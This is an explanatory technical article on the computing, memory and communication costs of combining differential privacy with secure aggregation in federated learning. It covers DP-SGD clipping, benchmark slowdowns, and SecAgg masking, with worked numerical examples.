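# The computational cost of combining differential privacy with secure multi-party computation in federated learning

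## What the two protections do and why they are combined

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its holders. The data holders, called clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them into a better model. The changes can still reveal the records used to compute them, so engineers add two protections. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In federated learning, it hides each client's changes from the server. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, and engineers achieve it by adding random noise. Both protections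 slow training down or make the model worse, and some of these effects arise only when the two are used together.

### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how the model's error changes with each parameter, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this several times on its own data and returns the result. The server then takes an average, weighted by how many records each client holds:

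w(new) = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the model that client k sends back, n_k is the number of records client k holds, and n is the total number of records across the chosen clients.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, now at 0.50, and three hospitals take part. Hospital A has 100 records and ends its local training at 0.80, hospital B has 300 and ends at 0.60, and hospital C has 600 and stays at 0.50. Weighted by number of records, the new value is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.56. The server could get the same result by adding the weighted changes, which are 0.03, 0.03 and 0, to the old value. Secure aggregation depends on the fact that the server needs only the total of these changes, 0.06, and not the separate figures.

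The repeated local steps are meant to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones upload at 1 MB per second or less, and found that extra local computation cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a gradient after every step.

### What an unprotected round exposes

A client's data can sometimes be recovered from its update. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that if a model takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron have a similar weakness. When only one image in a batch activates a given neuron, dividing the gradient of that neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias (the constant it adds) gives the exact image. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and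 Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this attack by subtracting each recovered image's contribution, which often isolates another image. An attacker who only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single update.

By contrast, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) concluded that reconstruction looks improbable against modern image networks, even when the batch holds one image. The two results are compatible because Valadi and colleagues tested attacks that start from a guessed image and adjust it until its gradient matches the observed one, and left out closed-form attacks like the cascade. The cascade also needs a particular kind of first layer and an update made from a single gradient step. The danger therefore depends a great deal on the architecture and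 the training procedure, which makes it harder to decide whether to approve a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might allow reconstruction of sensitive information, and the pilot was not extended.

Hiding individual updates from the server would block such attacks, but the combined result also leaks data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary client who sees only what every client receives. The attacker compares the model before and after a round, works out the average gradient, removes its own share, and searches for sentences whose gradients fit what remains. Each time it finds a sentence, it subtracts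 that sentence's gradient, which makes the next one easier to find. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word, from averages that combined so many sentences that earlier methods recovered none. Secure aggregation would not have prevented this, because the attacker doesn't need to see individual updates.

The finished model can also leak training data. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four clients fine-tuned language models on emails for 60 rounds, using each record only once. The researchers gave the model the first 80% of a training text and let it write the rest. A model with 8 billion parameters completed 0.4% of the samples almost perfectly in the first ten rounds and 1.5% in the last ten. Larger models tended to leak more.

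The evidence on health records is weaker. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on pooled hospital records, not a federated one. The model predicted sensitive diagnoses little better than chance when given only a patient's demographic details. It did clearly better when given the first 50 codes of the patient's record, though some of those predictions came from sound clinical inference rather than memory. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports faint traces of labels that the researchers had planted, and no reliable reconstruction of any patient. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that attempts to guess whether a person's record was in the training data, known as membership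 inference, are so rarely conclusive that developers who fear them may give up accuracy unnecessarily.

The failure of one attack does not show that others will fail. The text attack of Shrikanth and colleagues worked under conditions where all earlier attacks had recovered nothing, so a hospital that had taken those failures as evidence of safety would have been wrong. Testing known attacks cannot establish a limit that also holds for attacks nobody has invented yet.

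### Differential privacy

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[f(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ R] + δ.

Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget. Smaller values mean stronger privacy, and δ allows for rare cases in which the main bound fails. The definition does not specify what "one person's data" covers. Patient-level privacy protects one record in a client's data, while client-level privacy protects everything a client holds. Client-level privacy is the natural choice for a phone with a single owner. For a hospital, it means hiding whether the whole institution took part, which is a much stronger requirement.

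*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the definition as a limit on an attacker who tries to tell the two datasets apart. For this attacker, e^ε times the false-alarm rate plus the missed-detection rate must be at least 1 − δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 5% false-alarm rate misses at least 86% of the people who were in the data. With ε = 8, the inequality does not limit the attacker at that false-alarm rate.

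To meet a given privacy budget, the designer first needs the sensitivity, which *Lotto* (2024) defines as the largest change that including one client's data can cause in the aggregate. Raw updates have no upper limit, so each client clips its update, scaling it down to length c if it is longer than that fixed bound. With c = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), and no client can move the sum by more than 1. (Patient-level privacy requires clipping each record's gradient separately during local training, which takes more computation.) The protocol then adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. The noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of that noise divided by c.

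*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) gives formulas for calculating the privacy budget from the amount of noise. To a first approximation, one noisy sum with noise multiplier σ has a privacy parameter of a = 1/σ in a variant called concentrated DP, and this converts to an ordinary ε of at most a²/2 + a·√(2 ln(1/δ)). For δ = 0.00001, this bound is about 5.3 when σ = 1 and about 0.49 when σ = 10.

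Those figures are for one round, and training takes many. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) calls composition the most important property of DP. Composition means that several private analyses of the same people are still private when taken together, though the combined guarantee is weaker. The simplest rule adds the ε values, so 100 rounds at ε ≈ 0.49 would give a total of about 49. Concentrated DP gives a tighter bound because its parameter grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. With a noise multiplier of 10, the parameter after 100 rounds is √100/10 = 1, and ε is about 5.3.

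The guarantee also holds no matter what people later do with the output, a property called post-processing immunity. The finished model is computed from the noisy sums, so the noise added during the training rounds protects it too.

### Secure aggregation

MPC protects the inputs to a computation, often by splitting each input into secret shares. A client holding the number 7 can split it into 42, 91 and 74, which add up to 207, or 7 if only the last two digits are kept. It sends one share to each of three servers. Any two of the shares look random and reveal nothing about the 7. A second client splits 5 into 60, 13 and 32 in the same way. Each server adds its two shares, again keeping only the last two digits, and the results are 2, 4 and 6. These add up to 12, the correct total, and no server has received the 7 or the 5.

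Secure aggregation is a form of MPC that computes only sums. The server learns the total of the clients' updates but no individual update. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) uses several servers and additive shares much like those above. SecAgg, the widely used protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues (2017), uses one server, and clients add random masks that cancel in the sum.

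### Why each needs the other

Secure aggregation outputs a total that is exact apart from rounding, and exact totals can reveal individual data. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, illustrate this with a company of 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires one more person and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can compute 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 to learn that the new employee earns $630,000. Federated learning likewise releases a new average every round. The other clients' updates obscure each contribution to some degree, but nobody controls how much or can quantify the protection with an ε.

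DP without cryptography raises a different problem, which is who adds the noise. *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2022) compares three arrangements. In central DP, the server adds noise to the sum, so clients must trust it with their raw updates. In local DP, each client adds enough noise on its own to protect its update. In distributed DP, each client adds a small part of the noise, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the total, which contains enough noise.

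Suppose 100 clients take part, the clipping bound is 1, and the privacy budget requires noise with standard deviation σ in the sum. When independent noise terms are added, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. Under distributed DP, each client adds noise with standard deviation σ/10, so each variance is σ²/100 and the 100 variances sum to σ². Under local DP, each client adds noise with standard deviation σ, so the variances sum to 100σ² and the noise in the total has standard deviation 10σ.

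| Form of DP | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | What clients must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | σ | the server, with raw updates |
| Local | σ | 10σ | nothing outside their own device |
| Distributed | σ/10 | σ | secure aggregation and enough honest clients |

Local DP's error relative to distributed DP's grows with the square root of the number of clients. With 100 clients, the error in the average is σ/100 under distributed DP and σ/10 under local DP. A local-DP system would need 10,000 clients to match the distributed one with 100.

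Distributed DP achieves this accuracy by relying entirely on the cryptography. If σ is 1, the sum has ε ≈ 5.3 for the round. If the server saw one client's update before aggregation, that update would contain noise of only 0.1, and the same formula would give an ε of about 98, which is effectively no protection.

Some biomedical projects use secure aggregation without adding noise. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for gene-expression data, calls the two protections complementary but relies on secure aggregation and on experiments to find settings that appear safe. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) runs a membership inference attack on its own released results. Leaving out the noise preserves accuracy and may be reasonable for a small, low-dimensional summary. However, testing one attack does not put an upper limit on what other attacks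 could reveal.

### Who the attacker is

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but inspects everything it receives. The tensor decomposition project assumes that its coordinator and every site behave this way, and the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues requires only an honest-but-curious party. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. For example, a malicious server could tamper with the model it sends out or skip noise it had promised to add. Protection against malicious parties generally takes extra checks and messages, so overhead figures are hard to interpret without knowing the threat model.

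Colluding parties pool what they know, and colluding clients can subtract their own noise from the total. If 10 of 100 clients collude with the server, the noise protecting the others falls from σ to about 0.95σ. Jiang and colleagues assume that collusion stays mild, since corrupting even 1% of Apple's two billion devices would mean taking over 20 million of them. A federation of five hospitals can't rely on size in this way, because just two colluding members would cut the noise to 0.77σ.

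### Four costs to keep apart

The first two measures are the time per round and the amount of data sent. One of the image models in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, each client uploads about 6.7 MB per round, which takes nearly seven seconds at 1 MB per second, before any protection is added. Secure aggregation increases both the time and the data. Each total also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a method with slower rounds can still finish first if it needs fewer of them.

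The fourth drawback is lower accuracy, mainly from clipping and noise. Designers can sometimes recover accuracy by running more rounds, but every round uses some of the privacy budget. In the example with a noise multiplier of 10, going from 100 rounds to 400 raises ε from 5.3 to about 11.6, and keeping it at 5.3 would require doubling the noise in every round.

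## The cost of clipping and noise on the client

Clipping and adding noise take computing time and memory on the client before it sends an update. Most of the extra work is clipping, and the amount depends on whom the privacy guarantee protects. A hospital that wants to protect individual patients must clip a separate gradient for every record it trains on, which can make training several times slower. If the guarantee only has to protect whole clients, each client clips one finished update per round, which adds very little work.

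### One step of private training

The standard method for protecting single records is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters with the average gradient of a small batch of examples. The private version, as Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, describe it, works like this:

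1. Draw a random batch by including each example independently with the same probability (Poisson sampling).
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.

In symbols, the new parameters are

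θ(new) = θ − (η / L) · ( Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + σC · z )

Here g_i is the gradient of example i, ‖g_i‖ is its length, L is the expected batch size, η is the learning rate (step size), and z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose C = 1, σ = 1, and the batch holds two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). Clipping shrinks the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged because it is already shorter than C. Their sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (0.5, −1.1), the noisy sum is (1.4, −0.7), and dividing by 2 gives (0.7, −0.35). With a learning rate of 0.1, the two parameters change by −0.07 and +0.035.

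Clipping only the sum of the gradients would take much less computation than clipping each gradient separately, but the noise needed to hide one record would also hide most of the information in the batch. The clipped sum would have length at most C, while replacing one record could change it by up to 2C. With separate clipping, the sum of 64 gradients can reach a length of 64C, and no single record contributes more than C.

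### Why separate gradients are slow

Ordinary training is fast because a graphics processor (GPU) handles a whole batch at once. The forward pass computes the model's predictions, and the backward pass works back through the layers to find the gradient. For a fully connected layer, the batch's gradient comes from one matrix multiplication, which adds up the examples' contributions as it multiplies, so each example's gradient is never stored in memory. According to Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) in *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, standard software is designed this way, so it computes gradients efficiently for batches but not for single examples.

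DP-SGD needs each example's gradient separately, before the gradients are summed. This hardly changes the number of multiplications, but the GPU has to move far more data. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a straightforward implementation in which the GPU writes every gradient to its main memory, reads it back to measure its length, and reads it again to scale it.

Memory use therefore grows with the batch size multiplied by the number of parameters. For a model with 11 million parameters, about the size of the image network ResNet-18, one summed gradient takes 44 MB if each number is stored in four bytes. Storing a separate gradient for each example in a batch of 64 takes about 2.8 GB. A batch of 256 would need about 11.3 GB for the gradients alone, nearly the whole memory of a 12 GB graphics card. Fine-tuning only a small part of the model reduces this in proportion.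 With 110,000 trainable parameters, the gradients for a batch of 64 take about 28 MB.

Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues measured where the time goes in Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, on an A100, a data-centre GPU. With equal batches, the backward pass took 681 milliseconds with Opacus and 164 in ordinary training. Scaling and adding up the gradients took 27 milliseconds, so most of the extra time went into producing a separate gradient for each example. Storing these gradients also took memory, which forced the batches to shrink. For an image model with 87 million parameters, a 40 GB GPU could hold 268 images in ordinary training and 35 with Opacus.

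### Clipping every record or one update per round

*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* describes a 2026 case study in which five clients hold about 6,000 records each and go through them five times per round in batches of 32. With patient-level privacy, each client takes about 937 DP-SGD steps and clips about 30,000 gradients per round, or three million over 100 rounds. With client-level privacy, the same client would train in the ordinary way and clip once per round, or 100 times in total.

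Clipping a finished update takes about three operations per parameter: one to square the value, one to add the square to a running total, and one to scale the value. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) uses the common estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. Training a fully connected network takes about the same number for each record. Processing 30,000 records therefore takes about 180,000 operations per parameter, and clipping the finished update adds less than 0.002% to that.

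In *pfl-research*, Granqvist, Song and colleagues (2024) measured how much time client-level privacy adds to a simulation of federated training on images. On four A100 GPUs, the run took 1.77 hours without clipping and noise and 1.93 hours with them, which is 9% longer. A real round also includes time for sending data, so the percentage would be smaller. The 9% figure does not apply to systems like that of Wei and colleagues, whose clients clip every sample's gradient. Published figures for the overhead of clipping can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other, because "clipping" can involve very different amounts of work.

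Client-level privacy also lets clients train for longer between messages. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a client releases one noisy update per round, however many local steps went into it, whereas under record-level DP-SGD every step is a separate release and uses some of the privacy budget. When hospitals share the work of adding noise, patient-level privacy can also require a secure aggregation after every training step. In DeCaPH, which Fang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) built for hospital networks, each hospital computes and clips the gradients for one batch, adds its part of the noise, and sends the result for secure aggregation. The hospitals repeat this for every batch.

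Client-level privacy lowers accuracy when there are few clients. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) applies it to five institutions, each of which contributes an update of length at most C, regardless of how many records it holds. The sum of the five updates therefore has length at most 5C, and each coordinate carries noise with standard deviation σC. If each institution instead clipped the gradient of every record in a batch of 32 separately, the sum could reach length 160C with the same noise. A small hospital network that chooses client-level clipping to save computing time may get a model too noisy to use.

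### Getting the clipped sum without storing every gradient

The simplest way to save memory is to process one example at a time, but this leaves most of the GPU idle. Ziller and colleagues measured this trade-off on chest X-rays in 2021, with batches of 32. A library that processed the images one by one took 73 seconds for 25 batches and used about 2 GB of memory. Opacus, which stored all the separate gradients, took 16 seconds and used about 7 GB.

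A compromise is to process a few examples at a time, clip each example's gradient, add the clipped gradients to a running total and then discard the individual gradients. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of the same name that uses this method. For the model with 11 million parameters, storing separate gradients for eight examples at a time would take 352 MB instead of 2.8 GB.

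In other methods, the client needs only the length of each example's gradient. It then multiplies each example's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by min(1, C/length) and runs an ordinary backward pass on the sum of the weighted losses. Scaling a loss scales its gradient by the same factor, so this pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

Ghost clipping finds the length of each example's gradient without building the gradient. In a fully connected layer that handles one list of numbers per example, each entry of the gradient is an entry of the layer's input multiplied by an entry of the error signal that comes back from the layer's output. The length of the gradient is therefore the length of the input times the length of the error signal. If the input is (3, 4) and the error signal is (1, 2, 2), the gradient has six entries, but the client can calculate its length as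 5 × 3 = 15 without computing any of them. With C = 3 and only this layer in the model, the example's loss would get a weight of 3/15 = 0.2.

Ghost clipping needs a second backward pass. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) introduced book-keeping, which avoids the second pass by storing the error signals from the first and reusing them, but uses somewhat more memory. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues could fit 35 images on a 40 GB GPU with Opacus, 257 with ghost clipping and 209 with book-keeping.

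Ghost clipping is less attractive for long texts. A text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so ghost clipping has to compare every token with every other to find the gradient's length. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed at 2T² numbers for a text of T tokens. The largest layer it examines in Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, has a gradient with 16.8 million entries. For that layer, ghost clipping needs 2.1 million numbers for a text of 1,024 tokens, an eighth of what storing the gradient would take. For a text of 4,096 tokens it needs 33.6 million, twice what storing the gradient would take.

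Ullah and colleagues instead estimate each gradient's length from a small number of random projections. With 32 projections, peak memory for that layer fell by 39% compared with building each gradient one layer at a time. If an estimate is too low, the gradient can still be longer than C after clipping, so the method needs a little more noise. At ε = 0.7, the noise multiplier rose from 4.07 to 4.35. At ε = 2 and ε = 9, fine-tuned models did about as well as with exact clipping.

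### Slowdowns in recent benchmarks

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) repeats an older estimate that DP-SGD takes 10 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Newer software is usually much faster. Wang and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, an older language model that comes in several sizes, using texts of 1,024 tokens on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Their own method, FlashDP, computes the gradient and its length, clips the gradient and adds the noise in a single stage of GPU work. The figures below are training speeds as a percentage of the speed without privacy.

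| Model and batch size | Opacus | Ghost clipping | Book-keeping | FlashDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 1 | 32% | 20% | 54% | 64% |
| GPT-2 small, 8 | 69% | 51% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-2 large, 1 | 43% | 46% | 69% | 89% |
| GPT-2 large, 4 | out of memory | 66% | 70% | 84% |

Ghost clipping was often the slowest method, but it used the least memory. For GPT-2 large with a batch size of 1, it used 21.7 GB, compared with 39.9 GB for Opacus and 24.8 GB for ordinary training. FlashDP reached 90% of ordinary speed on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model spread over four A100 GPUs. All these tests clipped each layer's gradient separately, which is easier to do quickly than clipping the gradient as a whole, because the GPU can clip one layer without waiting for the gradient lengths of the others.

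McKenna and colleagues tested a much cheaper card, the RTX 3060 with 12 GB, on models with roughly 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. They tried batch sizes in powers of two and kept the fastest for each model. With JAX-Privacy, convolutional image networks, which slide small filters across the image, ran at 41–50% of their ordinary speed. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, ran at 62–75%. State-space models, another type of sequence network, ran at 80–100%.

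The software mattered as much as the model. On the medium-sized convolutional network, Opacus was more than ten times slower than ordinary training in the same framework, and JAX-Privacy processed nearly five times as many images per second as Opacus. JAX-Privacy's developers ran this comparison with default settings for both libraries, so Opacus might do better if well tuned. Even so, a hospital that finds private training ten times slower should try other software before weakening the privacy guarantee.

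### Why noise costs little

The client draws noise once per step, not once per example. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* notes that the computation needed to generate noise grows with the number of parameters and steps, but not with the batch size. A model with 11 million parameters needs 11 million random numbers per step, whether the batch holds 64 records or 25,000. GPUs can draw these numbers in parallel.

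A stronger privacy guarantee doesn't make a training step slower. The program draws numbers from a standard normal distribution and multiplies them by σC, so moving from ε = 8 to ε = 1 changes the multiplier but not the number of draws. The privacy budget can still affect total training time if the designer uses more steps or larger batches to offset the extra noise.

Adding noise can be slow on weak devices. In *PiPar* (Zhang, Rodgers and colleagues, 2023), adding noise to every parameter of models trained on small devices with 1.2 GHz processors took up to 11.7 seconds per pass through the data. When the devices held only the first layers of the model and a server held the rest, the overhead was at most 0.16 seconds. Some newer training methods also use noise that is correlated from one step to the next, which means keeping a record of earlier noise in memory. Secure aggregation works with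 whole numbers, so it calls for discrete noise.

### Limits on the model and the batch

Clipping limits a record's influence only if the record affects only its own gradient. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, breaks this condition by rescaling each example using the mean and variance of the whole batch. One patient's scan then changes the gradients for all the other patients in the batch, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that patient's contribution. A hospital that starts from an existing model with batch normalisation must therefore replace those layers before private training, often with group normalisation, which uses only values from a single example.

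The faster clipping methods have their own restrictions. Ghost clipping needs a separate formula for each type of layer, and Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues could not test it on their ResNet image networks because the available libraries did not support one of the layers. In 2021, Ziller and colleagues had a similar problem with Opacus, which did not support a type of layer in the original U-Net, a network for outlining organs in scans.

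DP-SGD also works better with large batches, because the noise in the sum stays the same size as the batch grows, so its effect on the average shrinks. With C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate of the average is about 0.016 for a batch of 64 and 0.00004 for a batch of 25,000. A larger batch also includes each record more often and so uses more of the privacy budget per step, which offsets part of this gain. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues typically used batches of about 25,000 images on GPUs that could hold fewer than 300 at a time. They processed each batch in pieces, accumulated the clipped gradients, and added the noise once at the end, which gives the same guarantee as processing the whole batch at once. A hospital with 6,000 records can't form such a batch alone, so it depends on the other hospitals to make the sum large enough.

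Poisson sampling also adds computation because the number of records varies from batch to batch. Software that compiles its code for a fixed batch size has to recompile whenever the size changes, unless it pads the batches with dummy examples. Many programs avoid the problem by shuffling the data and cutting it into equal batches, but McKenna and colleagues warn that this invalidates a privacy guarantee calculated for Poisson sampling. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues wrote a version with Poisson sampling and padded batches that was still only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training in PyTorch. They also found that the papers that introduced book-keeping and a mixed form of ghost clipping never mention Poisson sampling, so the speeds in those papers may not apply to training that meets the guarantee.

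## The cost of hiding each update

After clipping its update, a client has to send it in a form that the server can add to other updates but not read. SecAgg does this with random masks that cancel in the sum. Clients exchange little data to agree on the masks, but generating them takes a lot of computing, and the server's part of that work grows sharply when clients drop out. Later protocols cut this work but send more data, use heavier cryptography or rely on a small group of clients.

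### How SecAgg works

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed SecAgg for phones, which usually can't contact each other directly and often lose their connection. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the updates 7, 12 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called the pairwise mask. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 40, clients 1 and 3 on 85, and clients 2 and 3 on 31. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

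- Client 1 sends 7 + 40 + 85 = 132, which becomes 32.
- Client 2 sends 12 − 40 + 31 = 3.
- Client 3 sends 5 − 85 − 31 = −111, which becomes 89 after adding 200.

The server adds 32, 3 and 89 to get 124, and keeps the last two digits, 24. This is the correct total because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The three numbers look random on their own.

A real update contains many numbers, and each needs its own mask. The full protocol has four stages:

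1. Key agreement. Each client creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys around. Any two clients can combine their own secret key with the other's public key to get the same short seed, which the server cannot work out.
2. Secret sharing. Each client also picks a seed for a self-mask, an extra mask that no other client adds or subtracts. It splits its secret key and its self-mask seed into shares and sends one share of each to every other client, encrypted, through the server.
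3. Masking and upload. Each client expands its seeds into masks as long as the update, using a pseudorandom generator (a program that turns a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers). It applies the self-mask and all the pairwise masks, and uploads the result.
4. Recovery. The server tells the remaining clients which uploads arrived. They send it shares of the self-mask seed for each client that uploaded, and shares of the secret key for each client that dropped out. The server rebuilds the missing masks and removes them from the sum.

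SecAgg uses secret sharing in which any t of the n shares are enough to recover the secret, so recovery still works if more clients drop out, as long as t shares remain available. For t = 2, a client can draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at its secret and give each of the other clients a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. If the client uses modular arithmetic, a single point reveals nothing about the secret. For larger t, the client uses a curve of higher degree, which takes more points to determine.

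Suppose client 3 drops out before uploading. Ignoring self-masks, the server has 32 and 3, which sum to 35. That sum still contains the masks 85 and 31, so the server rebuilds client 3's secret key, recomputes the two masks and subtracts them. The result is 35 − 116 = −81, which is 19 modulo 100, the sum of the remaining clients' updates, 7 and 12.

The self-mask protects a client that was slow but hadn't dropped out. If client 3's upload of 89 arrived after the recovery, the server could add 85 and 31 to get 205, which reduces to 5, the client's update. With a self-mask of 9, the late upload is 98 and the same calculation gives 14. The server can't also remove the 9, because honest clients never release both kinds of share for the same client.

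### What SecAgg costs

Bonawitz and colleagues give the following costs for n clients and an update of d numbers, leaving out constant factors.

| | Computation | Data sent and received |
|---|---|---|
| Each client | n² + nd | n + d |
| Server | n²d at worst | n² + nd |

The n² term in a client's computation comes from making the secret shares, and the nd term comes from expanding n masks. Each client's communication grows only with n + d because clients exchange short keys and shares instead of whole masks.

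The server's computation depends on how many clients drop out. If q of the n clients do, it has to expand n − q self-masks and q(n − q) pairwise masks. With 100 clients, a million parameters and no dropouts, it expands 100 self-masks, or 100 million numbers. If 10 clients drop out, it expands 90 self-masks and 900 pairwise masks, or 990 million numbers. Each client expands 100 masks whether or not others drop out.

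Bonawitz and colleagues timed a prototype on one core of a workstation, with updates of 100,000 values. The figures below cover only the server's computation.

| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62.2 s | 143.4 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 180.9 s | 413.8 s |

Expanding masks accounts for nearly all of this time. With 500 clients, the server expanded 22,950 masks at 10% dropout and 52,850 at 30%, processing about 37 million mask numbers per second in both cases. At that speed, the example with 100 clients and a million parameters would take about 3 seconds without dropouts and 27 seconds with ten. The masks don't depend on each other, so a server with many cores could expand them in parallel.

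The test assumed that clients drop out at the worst moment, after sharing their secrets but before uploading. *Turbo-Aggregate* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) puts the usual dropout rate at 6–10%, so the middle column is closer to normal conditions than the last. Each client needed 0.85 seconds with 500 clients and 1.7 seconds with 1,000. These simulated clients also ran on the workstation, so a phone would probably take longer.

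SecAgg adds little data when the model is large. If 100 clients each send a million 16-bit values, each masked value needs 23 bits to keep the sum from overflowing, so each client's upload grows from 2 MB to about 2.9 MB. Keys and shares add only about 22 KB, but this overhead grows with the number of clients. For 16,384 clients, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that SecAgg multiplies the data by 3.62 for an update of about a million values, and by 1.98 for one of about 17 million.

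Clients can spend longer waiting than computing. When Bonawitz and colleagues ran 500 clients in separate data centres, each client took 13.2 seconds on average, including network delays and waiting for other clients. The machines were also doing other work, so it is hard to say how much of that time the protocol caused. How much SecAgg lengthens a full round also depends on how long local training takes.

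The terms in n², which most later protocols aim to reduce, hardly matter for a small hospital network. With five hospitals and a model of 11 million parameters, each hospital generates 55 million mask numbers per round, which would take less than a second at the speed of the prototype's clients.

Jaramillo-Velez, Rajput and colleagues (2025), in *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, tested a protocol with 5 to 30 institutions in which each pair exchanges a complete random mask instead of a seed. Privacy then doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption about the pseudorandom generator, but each client has to handle nd numbers, where n is the number of institutions and d the number of parameters. For 30 institutions and 11 million parameters at four bytes each, that is about 1.3 GB per client per round, compared with 44 MB for the update alone. The protocol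 can't recover from a dropout, so every institution must finish every round.

Masks don't change the total, but the rounding needed for modular arithmetic can. With 30 clients and a 31-bit range of whole numbers, Jaramillo-Velez and colleagues measured 70.1% accuracy on a standard image task, compared with 71.0% without secure aggregation, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A 15-bit range badly distorted the combined model. Their own protocol avoids the problem by masking fractions between 0 and 1 instead of whole numbers.

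### Splitting each update among several servers

The other main design is additive secret sharing, the method in the earlier example where three servers added shares of 7 and 5. Each client sends one share of its update to each of m servers, and no masks have to cancel between clients.

Splitting an update among servers takes little computation. With m servers, n clients and d parameters, each client draws (m − 1)d random numbers and subtracts them from its update, and each server performs about nd additions. With three servers and a million parameters, a client draws 2 million random numbers, compared with 100 million for SecAgg with 100 clients. If a client drops out, no recovery work is needed because the servers can agree to leave that client out.

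The upload, however, is m times as large. At four bytes per parameter, a million-parameter update grows from 4 MB to 12 MB with three servers, which takes 12 seconds instead of 4 at an upload speed of 1 MB per second. All but one of the shares are purely random, so a client can avoid most of this increase by sending short seeds in their place. The upload is then only slightly longer than d, but each server that receives seeds must expand one per client into a full share.

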